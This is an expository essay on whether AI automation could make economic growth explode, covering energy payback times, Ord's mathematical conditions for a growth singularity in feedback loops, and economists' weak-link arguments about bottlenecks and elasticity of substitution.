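The economy can't reinvest all its energy, so EROI − 1 has to be larger than the growth rate it supports. If population grows by 1% a year, EROI must be above 1.01 to keep energy per head constant, and higher still for energy per head to rise.

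Passing this threshold doesn't mean that the economy is doing well. In the simulation where solar power fuels lasting growth, EROI falls to about 1.05. In one simulation of a declining oil economy, EROI is negative at first but later rises above 1.01, even though output per head keeps falling. The ratio depends partly on investment choices. When panels yield more, people may put more energy into making them, which pushes the return on each unit of energy back down.

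The usual measure of EROI also leaves out time. It compares the energy a panel yields over its whole life with the energy spent on it. But a panel that returns the energy spent on it ten times over in a year can support much faster growth than one that takes 25 years. Payback time, which is how long a source takes to produce the energy that went into building it, is more useful for understanding growth.

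Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, giving it an energy payback time of ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, it can make a tenth of a panel each day, so the stock can't grow by more than 10% a day. This limit applies even if labour, materials and machinery are free. In general, the highest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, which is b in Lemoine's equation.

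Energy payback time also helps explain the low growth in his simulation. His parameters for that run imply that panels take about 18 years to generate the energy used to make them, while actual utility-scale silicon panels take about one. At one year, his formula would give growth in output per head of about 6.5% a year instead of 0.2–0.3%, provided that energy could replace the workers and machinery that make panels.

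### How much energy limits an automated economy

In 2026 the physicist Damon Binder, who wrote the *AI Industrial Explosion* series, estimated payback times for each industry in an automated version of the US economy. In this version, robots and computers do all the work, factories run at emergency levels of use, and capital that exists only to serve human workers is gone. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives examples of such capital and other costs, including managers' offices, driver's cabs in vehicles and lunches a mining company buys for its workers. Binder also computed the whole economy's maximum growth rate, or self-reproduction rate.

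| | Present fuels | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback: oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Payback: electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback: machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback: iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Maximum growth rate of the economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

With continuous compounding, a rate of 1.15 a year doubles the economy about every seven months, and 0.48 doubles it about every seventeen.

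Energy is clearly the main constraint in the solar economy. Electricity's payback time of about 1.6 years limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy reaches three-quarters of that limit. No other industry listed is nearly as slow.

Energy is much less of a constraint with present fuels. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback, but it would still allow growth of up to 9 a year, far above the economy's maximum of 1.15. Most of the limit comes from the many goods that industries need from one another. When Binder makes energy free, the maximum rises only to about 1.5 a year, because the industries that make machinery and steel then hold growth back. Free energy therefore shortens the time the economy takes to reproduce itself (one divided by the growth rate) from a little over ten months to eight.

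Binder compares energy sources by how fast they let an economy grow, while Lemoine considers whether they can sustain growth. Solar power is the final stage in Lemoine's sequence and the only source that can sustain growth by itself. Binder finds that, with today's panels, a solar economy has less than half the maximum growth rate of one that burns fossil fuels. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but Binder expects the carbon dioxide emissions to become vast long before reserves ran out.

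### A solar system designed to multiply

Today's solar panels have to last for decades, so Binder designed a power system for growth instead. Its panel is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. A machine rolls it out over the ground and staples it down. Batteries that store energy by rusting and un-rusting iron supply power overnight, and power lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

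The whole system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as went into its materials. Almost two-thirds of that energy went into cables, converters and transmission towers, and less than a fifth into the panels. Without the long-distance lines, it would take just over four days.

Factories add to the bill. Over a long life, a smelter spreads the energy that built it across a huge amount of metal. In a fast-growing economy most smelters are new and have produced little so far, so each tonne of metal has to carry more of that energy. Binder finds that, with growth at a rate g per day, total payback is about 10.4 + 154g days. Since the highest growth rate is one divided by payback,

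154g² + 10.4g = 1

This gives growth of about 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Some of the gain over today's panels comes from new technology. The cells stack two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Laboratories have reached 28% efficiency with such cells, but nobody makes them at scale. Binder assumes 25%, not far above a good silicon panel, so their advantage is mostly that they need very little material. He bases the ten-day figure on the energy that current industrial processes use to make the materials, so it doesn't depend on better smelting or chemistry. If every process used the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the figure would fall to 3.4 days.

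Accepting short-lived equipment probably matters more. Most of an ordinary panel's mass is there to protect it outdoors for decades, but Binder designs every part to last one year instead of 25. Forethought's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, covers why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. When the stock of equipment doubles every 16 days, very little of it is old enough to need replacing, whereas an economy growing by 2% a year would have to replace nearly all of it every year.

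Binder doesn't say how many days each change takes off the payback time, and their effects are hard to separate, since a thin cell in plastic film is practical partly because it only has to last a year. But he says low material use and short lifetimes matter most. Even with its short life, a one-year system with a ten-day payback returns the energy used to make it about 35 times over, compared with about 25 times for a panel that takes a year to pay back and lasts 25 years. The two therefore have a similar energy return on investment (EROI), the usual measure, although the one-year system pays back about 35 times as fast.

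Binder's leaner factory designs also help, but the result doesn't depend on them. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the system would double in 32 days instead of 13, before adding construction delays, which is still very fast.

The design exists only on paper, and Binder developed it with help from the AI model Claude. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks the energy payback time of roughly ten days is fairly robust because the energy used to build the design is spread across many parts. The batteries are a weak point because the design needs one catalyst to last a year, and researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* had earlier objected that four hours of batteries would be far from enough to make solar power reliable.

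Even if the design works, two weeks is the doubling time of the energy system, not the whole economy. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains.

### One step up, or a rate that keeps rising

Shortening the energy payback time raises the maximum growth rate once. If the payback time then stays constant, growth is exponential again. Trammell and Korinek likewise expect that automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, and that automating research as well would accelerate the change.

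Lemoine's sequence of energy sources doesn't produce continual acceleration either. Without technical progress, moving from wood to coal raises long-run growth in output per head from slightly negative to zero, and moving to oil leaves it at zero at best. Growth becomes positive only with solar panels made by robots or made with energy in place of other inputs, and the sequence ends there. Growth might speed up during each transition, but the growth rate would then level off.

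Energy alone could produce hyperbolic growth only if the payback time kept shrinking as the energy supply grew. If it halved each time the supply doubled, the growth rate would double each time, which is the power law with r equal to 2. But the payback time can halve only seven or eight times between 1.6 years and 3.4 days, the thermodynamic limit for Binder's design. Growth would accelerate enormously, then stop accelerating unless someone found a different way to capture energy. Other ways may exist, since the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours, although they can't generate electricity or move it over long distances.

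Land would run out at about the same stage. Binder puts world power use at 18 terawatts and estimates that his system would produce about 6,000 if it covered all land. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes a little over eight doublings, or less than five months at one doubling every 16 days.

Other industries would probably stop the acceleration earlier. If machinery and steel stay as they are, no improvement on present fuels can raise the growth rate of Binder's automated economy above about 1.5 a year. The gain would be larger starting from today's solar power, perhaps threefold, but growth should end near the same limit. To grow faster, the economy would also need machine tools, steel and everything else to reproduce faster, which cheaper energy alone doesn't achieve.

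Energy can be the bottleneck that sets the growth rate, and easing it could make growth much faster with little new science. On this evidence, though, the growth rate would make one large jump rather than keep rising. In Binder's solar system, waiting also becomes a serious limit once payback falls to days. Physical processing takes only a day or two on average, so a few days of loading, storage and transport at each link in the supply chain would cause more delay than the processing itself, and extra energy would do little to shorten that delay.

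## The case that production speed sets the growth rate

If a factory takes a year to build another like it, the number of factories can double every year. If it takes six months, the number can double twice a year, even though each factory still builds one copy at a time. The generation time of a feedback loop like this is the time it takes to complete one round. If production speed sets the growth rate, growth accelerates as generation time falls.

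The standard example is computers that speed up their own development. Suppose computers do all the research that makes computers faster, and at their original speed they need two years to double that speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

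*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Chalmers also quotes a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that contains the series of ever-shorter doublings. These doublings require every part of the work to speed up, including making the new chips. By the twentieth doubling, the computers would have two minutes to design, manufacture and install their successors.

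In Solomonoff's own model, the machines get cheaper and more numerous. He took the cost of computing to halve about every four years and assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, costs halve every two years. If people keep spending the same amount on machines, lower costs buy more artificial researchers, who bring costs down faster still. His equation is

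dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

Here c is the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, relative to the human community at the start. R is yearly spending on machines, scaled so that an R of 1 would buy the equivalent of that human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff calculated that the community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

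For large c, this is the power law with r equal to 2, as in Kremer's farming world, but with computers in place of people. Ideas make researchers cheaper, so there are more of them to produce new ideas. Solomonoff's equation therefore belongs to the knowledge view. Production speed matters in the version with ever-shorter doublings, where each round of the loop has to finish before the next can begin.

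### How much faster each generation has to be

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) showed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the feedback can be much weaker than a doubling per generation and still produce a singularity. In his model, computing power depends on the stock of knowledge, and computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, a better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, and a simpler processor design might double what a given number of circuits can do. The two gains multiply.

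Moravec thought this was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, there is still a singularity, but if it rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

Ord restates the result in terms of generations of machines. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of work to design, and the original machines would need two years to do that work. The table shows how long successive generations take in total.

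| Speed of the nth generation, compared with the first | 10 generations | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n times | 5.9 years | 15 years | 29 years | No finite time |
| n² times | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2ⁿ⁻¹ times | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit, though slowly. Speed still doubles about every 1.4 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. The threshold for a singularity is only slightly higher. A speedup of n log n or n log n log(log n) isn't enough, but either would be enough if its last factor were raised to any power above 1.

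So a small loss per generation could decide the outcome. *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes Hal Finney's doubt that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns and friction in coordinating ever more computers.

### Between exponential and hyperbolic growth

In the power law dA/dt = kAʳ, growth is exponential if r is 1 and reaches a singularity if r is even slightly higher. Ord asks whether this jump is a real feature of feedback loops or comes from choosing that formula. He allows the rate of change to be any function of A:

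dA/dt = f(A)

If A is rising at a rate of f(A), a small rise dA takes dA/f(A) of time. The time to get from the starting value A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small amounts:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the integral is finite. Starting from A = 1, the integral is 1 for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

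Ord's example of a function in between is A log A, with natural logarithms. The growth rate is then log A, which rises as A grows. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises slowly but without limit. Growth therefore accelerates forever and never reaches infinity.

Suppose A starts at 2 and time runs in years. The first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. They get shorter, but too slowly to add up to a finite total. The solution is

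A = A₀^(e^t)

This gives 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The growth is double-exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same kind of growth with a nearly identical formula, and also found that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity.

A law like this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula to a power above 1 because it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. But the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and harder problems or duplicated research could easily push growth out of it. Ord would treat this range as a minor case if real feedback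 were continuous.

### Growth in steps

In a continuous model, every improvement immediately starts contributing to further improvement, but real feedback loops take time. A new chip can't help design its successor until someone has made it, and a new AI model can't do research until its training has finished. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume goes up in steps separated by that delay.

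The difference is large when feedback is strong. Take f(A) = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in cycles. In the continuous model, A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after the length of one cycle. In the stepwise model, A increases by A² at the end of each cycle, so it goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1806

When the continuous model reaches infinity, the stepwise model has only reached 2. The stepwise model then grows double-exponentially and passes three million in the fifth cycle. Its growth accelerates, with gains of 100% in the first cycle, 200% in the second, 600% in the third and 4,200% in the fourth. But only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. This is true however strong the feedback is.

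Compounding frequency matters much less for exponential growth. A savings account that pays 10% once a year grows by 10%, and one that compounds continuously at the same rate grows by about 10.5%. With f(A) = A², the same change in timing turns a finite result into an infinite one. When cycles have a fixed length, any feedback that makes the percentage gain per cycle rise without limit produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. This is the normal result with fixed cycles, but it occurs in only a narrow range of continuous models.

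### Ord's condition for a singularity

Cycles can also get shorter as a system improves. Let Tₙ be the time the nth cycle takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the cycle times have an infinite total, only finitely many cycles finish by any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many cycles finish before some date and carry A past every level.

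Larger gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. The cycle times add up without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if that cycle adds only 1/n to A, because the gains add up without limit while all the cycles together take about 100.6 years.

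In that case A gains only about 516 in the first hundred years, and the rest of its growth comes in the remaining seven months. If A starts at 1, its growth rate falls for about sixty years, to below 3% a year, before it begins to rise. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast growth will be over any period that people could observe.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, but doubling time also depends on how much each cycle adds. The stepwise example shows the difference if we assume each cycle takes a year.

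| Cycle | Generation time | A at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

The doubling time falls towards zero, eventually halving with each cycle, much as in the example of the faster computers. But the number of doublings in a cycle rises just as fast, so each cycle still takes a year. Someone who tracked only doubling times could easily be wrong to expect a singularity. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

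Whether growth appears to accelerate can also depend on what A measures. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are a logarithm of their playing strength, so a steady rise in ratings is exponential growth in strength. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, though, because if one becomes infinite, so does the other.

Other measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If A is the average time a system works before making a mistake, an infinite A just means that it no longer makes mistakes. Ord thinks the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat like this. It measures the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, which wouldn't by itself make AI research any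 faster.

### Shorter cycles or larger gains

Growth in a stepwise loop accelerates if cycles get shorter while the percentage gain per cycle stays constant, or if the percentage gain rises while cycle length stays constant. So growth can accelerate without cycles getting shorter, but a singularity requires them to shorten.

The knowledge view and the view that one bottleneck sets the pace explain accelerating growth differently. Copying factories gives the same percentage gain in every cycle. Larger gains per cycle need increasing returns, and knowledge is the most durable source of those. But growth can also accelerate if the cycles get shorter, even when factories only copy themselves.

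Under Ord's theorem, the gains in each cycle can also be very small. Adding one factory per cycle would be enough for a singularity if the cycles shortened quickly enough. A singularity therefore doesn't mathematically require increasing returns or a growing stock of knowledge. It may still require them in practice, depending on what could keep shortening the cycles.

### What shortens the cycle

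In the example of computers that design computers, faster chips shorten the cycle, and research makes the chips faster. In Moravec's 1999 equations, the underlying quantity is "world knowledge". Ord discusses AI systems that find quicker ways to train their successors, and those methods are knowledge too. All three examples are therefore compatible with the knowledge view, even though speed is what changes the growth rate.

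Computing speed can still change without a change in what engineers know. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a thought experiment in which engineers at the chipmaker Intel receive computers from the future in sealed boxes. They can't learn how the machines work, so any acceleration that followed would come from better equipment. The same essay considers engineers who have to go back to computers from 1998, and it rejects the idea that their progress would fall to roughly its 1998 level. If that's right, faster computers are only one of several things that set the pace of chip design.

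Cycles can also get shorter without any research. Moving the microphone from 30 metres to three metres from the loudspeaker makes each feedback cycle ten times shorter. A builder can finish a factory sooner by working through the night, keeping parts in stock or building several sections at once, but each of these changes mostly raises the growth rate only once.

Growth itself might also reduce some delays. If the number of factories in a region quadruples, the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour roughly halves, so parts may not have to travel as far. This feedback from size to speed needs no new ideas. But it only affects transport, and once journeys are short, other delays take up most of the cycle.

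The knowledge view therefore seems right that a singularity requires accumulating knowledge, but too strong in saying that all acceleration does. Generation time can approach zero only if people or machines keep finding new ways to save time, and doing so endlessly would be hard to distinguish from accumulating knowledge. A large but limited reduction could come from using existing methods to remove one bottleneck after another. Going from ten years to one month takes only about seven halvings. How much of this reduction real factories can achieve depends on how fast production has sped up in practice and how quickly machines can physically be copied.

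It also matters how much a system must grow for each reduction in its doubling time. Suppose a self-building system doubles in every cycle, the first cycle takes a year, and each cycle is 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many cycles then fit into ten years, so the model has a singularity. But after eight doublings the cycle is still more than five months long, and the growth rate has only a little more than doubled. Binder's solar power system would cover all the world's land after a little over eight doublings of today's power use. If speed improved this slowly, growth could run out of room before it accelerated much.

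### Loops that overlap

New factories open every day rather than in batches, and AI researchers work on one model while another is still training. One could therefore object that growth is continuous, and that the stepwise model rules out singularities only because it assumes each batch must be finished before the next is started.

Ord's answer is an equation in which improvement is continuous but today's rate depends on what A was some time ago:

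dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Suppose the delay T is one year, f(A) = A², and A was 1 throughout the year before the start. Then A rises smoothly to 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13.3 after three and 78 after four. Growth accelerates as before, but there is still no singularity, because the increase during any year depends only on the previous year's values, which are finite. A singularity is possible only if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Starting other projects in the meantime doesn't remove the delay before a particular improvement has an effect.

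Real loops also have very different lengths. Ord suggests that, among the loops that could improve AI, a successor to the current method of printing chips might take decades, better methods for the main stage of training might take months, and changes to the software around a model might take seconds. If there is a shortest possible loop, the whole system can't grow faster than it would if every loop took that long.

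That limit can be too loose to be useful. If the shortest loop took ten seconds and each round added A², the series 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on would pass three million in less than a minute. To rule out something like this, Ord also claims that very short loops cover only a tiny part of the work and soon run out of improvements. For example, if an AI system keeps rewriting the software around its model but the model stays the same, he thinks the gains are very unlikely to continue indefinitely. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about technology and doesn't follow from the theorem.

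### When the cycle stops shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the example of the faster computers, suppose that manufacturing chips takes three months of the first two years and that faster computers can't shorten this step. Successive doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 and 4.3 months, with later ones approaching three months. The growth rate levels off at eight times its initial value, so there is no singularity after four years or at any other date.

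Ord expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, to go through similar phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, the time needed to build each generation falls and growth accelerates. The acceleration slows as this time nears the minimum machines can achieve, so a hyperbola could fit only the early part. Progress is then exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches a ceiling and levels off.

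The exponential phase depends on each cycle multiplying A by the same factor. If each cycle added the same amount instead, progress would become linear. If the percentage gain rose with each cycle, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would keep accelerating even after generation time reached its minimum.

The ceiling could be well below the greatest possible intelligence. Current types of chip and neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, may have limits far below what physics allows. Systems might also lack the data they need to learn some skills. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve and slows long before a singularity, but that nobody knows at what point AI research would slow.

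Even without this acceleration, a lasting increase in speed could matter a great deal. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

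## The case that the scarcest input holds growth back

If manufacturing a chip always takes three months, faster research can't produce a new generation of chips every two months. Economists who hold the weak-link view see the whole economy this way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that this idea explains most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers.

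### What happens when one input is unlimited

Economists usually describe bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). With two equally important inputs, X₁ and X₂, output is

Y = (½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the inner powers are −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. If X₁ becomes infinite, the first term disappears and output rises only to 2, because the economy still has just one unit of X₂.

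The same formula shows why easing a bottleneck can be valuable. When X₁ is 10 and X₂ is 1, doubling X₁ raises output by 5%, while doubling X₂ raises it by 83%. Supporters of the single-bottleneck view can therefore accept the formula. But as X₂ becomes plentiful, further increases in it raise output less and less, so growth can keep accelerating only if the economy can keep expanding whichever input is scarce at the time.

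Jones and Tonetti show more generally that if the tasks that now receive a share s of all spending become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows the gains for three values of the elasticity σ.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, taken as half of all labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
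| An input with half of all spending | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

If the elasticity were one, every gain in the table would be infinite. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most published estimates measure a slightly different quantity, how easily machines replace workers across an industry or a whole economy, and those they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because an industry with expensive workers can also automate more tasks. This makes labour look easier to replace than it is when the division of tasks between workers and machines stays the same.

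They also cite the history of computing. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of income on it as it became cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive.

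To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and that people could do in principle. They then asked it to judge how far machines had taken over each task by various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

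They combine this with official data on output, wages and capital, and estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had only improved at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

In their model of the future, a fixed share of output pays for research. Research improves machines a lot and people a little, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. New ideas follow the equation from the knowledge view, with research spending in place of people, λ = 1 and φ = −2.

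The model's growth forecast depends on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the pace typical of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

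In versions where machines can never do a few percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the slower simulation, nobody could tell for the next 75 years whether machines would eventually do every task.

Bottlenecks in this model delay acceleration rather than prevent it. Even in the slower simulation, if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year. Jones and Tonetti judge whether growth will explode by a measure of returns around the whole loop, which is roughly

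Φ = (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

Growth goes to infinity if Φ (phi) is above 1. With 0.5% for people's productivity, 1.7% for automation and 3% for output, Φ is just below 1 if the elasticity σ is 0.3 and about 1.3 if σ is 0.5. An elasticity well within the range of published estimates would therefore change the long-run prediction from very fast growth to a singularity.

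Successive drafts of the study show this sensitivity. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found growth would explode, though a rough calculation put the singularity 178 years away. By March they had lowered the elasticity to 0.3, and growth at the pace of private business no longer exploded unless machines eventually did every task. Their forecast for 2060 changed much less, from 19% above trend to 13%.

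The ChatGPT estimates are a more serious weakness, as acknowledged in the January draft. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The study gives a good account of how slowly growth could accelerate if automation continues much as before, but its dates are little more than illustrations.

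Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right in principle, because if machines can do every task, the economy can build more of them for whichever task is scarce, and doubling every input doubles output however low the elasticity is. The remaining disagreement is about when machines will be able to do every task. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, but these forecasts depend partly on the assumption that recent progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work.

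### Many bottlenecks at once

In Jones and Tonetti's account, growth is slow because one input, human labour, is scarce. The writer Magnus Vinding argues that growth has many bottlenecks of similar importance, including manufacturing, energy and scientific instruments. Human intelligence is one of them, so machines that surpass it would not necessarily cause explosive growth.

He credits tools and shared knowledge with most of the growth of the past 20,000 years, because they have changed enormously while people's brains have grown no larger. He also notes that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and that scientists use them everywhere. If intelligence were the main constraint, he would expect growth to be speeding up by now, but world economic growth slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

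Vinding also thinks that some past improvements can't be repeated. Many electric motors and pumps already run at around 90% efficiency, and signals cross the world at close to the speed of light. Solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late nineteenth century, but their efficiency could at most roughly double again.

A reader replied that progress comes mainly from new technologies, so limits on existing ones are weak evidence about future growth. The reader argued that someone writing two thousand years ago could have said that farming, cities and trade were one-time gains and that growth would never be so fast again. The reader also attributed the recent slowdown to the demographic transition. Vinding answered that American productivity growth has weakened even though the number of researchers has risen quickly.

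The long experience with computers fits the weak-link view well, since superhuman arithmetic should achieve little if people must do everything around it. But for the same reason, that experience is poor evidence about what would happen if machines did all the cognitive work. Vinding's argument is strongest against the idea that intelligence alone would be enough. Even AI research may have several bottlenecks, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses human labour, data and computing power as candidates. Vinding accepts that growth could become much faster but considers an explosion unlikely, especially one in which the economy doubles every three months or so.

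### Explosive growth from modest returns

In 2023 the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that explosive growth is hard to avoid once AI can replace human workers. They define explosive growth as about 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, summarises and criticises their argument.

Suppose machines and AI workers, which the economy can multiply, enter production with an exponent α. With technology fixed, doubling them multiplies output by 2^α. They also do research, and Erdil and Besiroglu take the return to research to be 0.32, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how fast ideas are getting harder to find. Returns are constant when α + 0.32 = 1, so that α is 0.68. Doubling the inputs then doubles output, because it multiplies output by about 1.6 directly and by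 another 1.25 through research. If α is above 0.68, growth becomes hyperbolic.

Jones and Tonetti's values of λ and φ imply nearly the same return to research, one third. The two studies therefore differ little on how research produces ideas and mainly on how soon machines can replace people in every task.

The FAI essay predicts that each additional AI worker will add less than the one before, and that the return to research will fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. It also points out that ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers, so increasing returns in one industry don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the whole economy. Finally, it warns that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

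The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a value of 0.68 already allows for strongly diminishing returns to AI workers. The pizza example is a better argument, since spreading research over more products could keep the growth rate constant. The objection about demand bears on whether anyone would want such growth, but hardly on whether factories could produce it.

A more serious problem is that α may not stay constant. Suppose an input that the economy can't multiply, such as land, earns 5% of income at first, so that α is 0.95. If σ is 0.5 and technology raises the productivity of all inputs equally, land's share rises as everything else becomes plentiful. After machines and AI workers have multiplied about ninefold, or just over three doublings, land earns 32% of income, α has fallen to 0.68, and increasing returns end. They could last much longer if research found ways to use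 less land, but a conservative starting value of α doesn't guarantee that growth will keep accelerating.

### If one task in twenty still needs people

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accepts that machines may be unable to do some tasks. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because workers freed from the other tasks can do the remaining ones. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the rest.

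To test the first part, suppose people do twenty equally important tasks, with the same number of workers on each. Machines then take over nineteen of them and do as much of each as anyone wants. The table shows the most that output can rise if workers stay in their original tasks and if they move to the remaining one. The first case uses a formula from Jones and Tonetti, and the second uses the same production function.

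| Elasticity between tasks | Freed workers don't move | Freed workers all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's twentyfold figure is the harshest case in the right-hand column, where each product needs every task in fixed proportions. The figure is cautious if workers can move freely between tasks, but the limit may be far lower if they can't. For example, if only one in ten of the freed workers can learn the last task, output can rise only 2.9 times under the same fixed proportions.

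The number of tasks that machines can't do also matters less than the share of working hours they take up. If they take up a quarter of all working hours, moving everyone else into them can at most quadruple the labor spent on them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. An office worker could learn to do either, but it would take more than a week.

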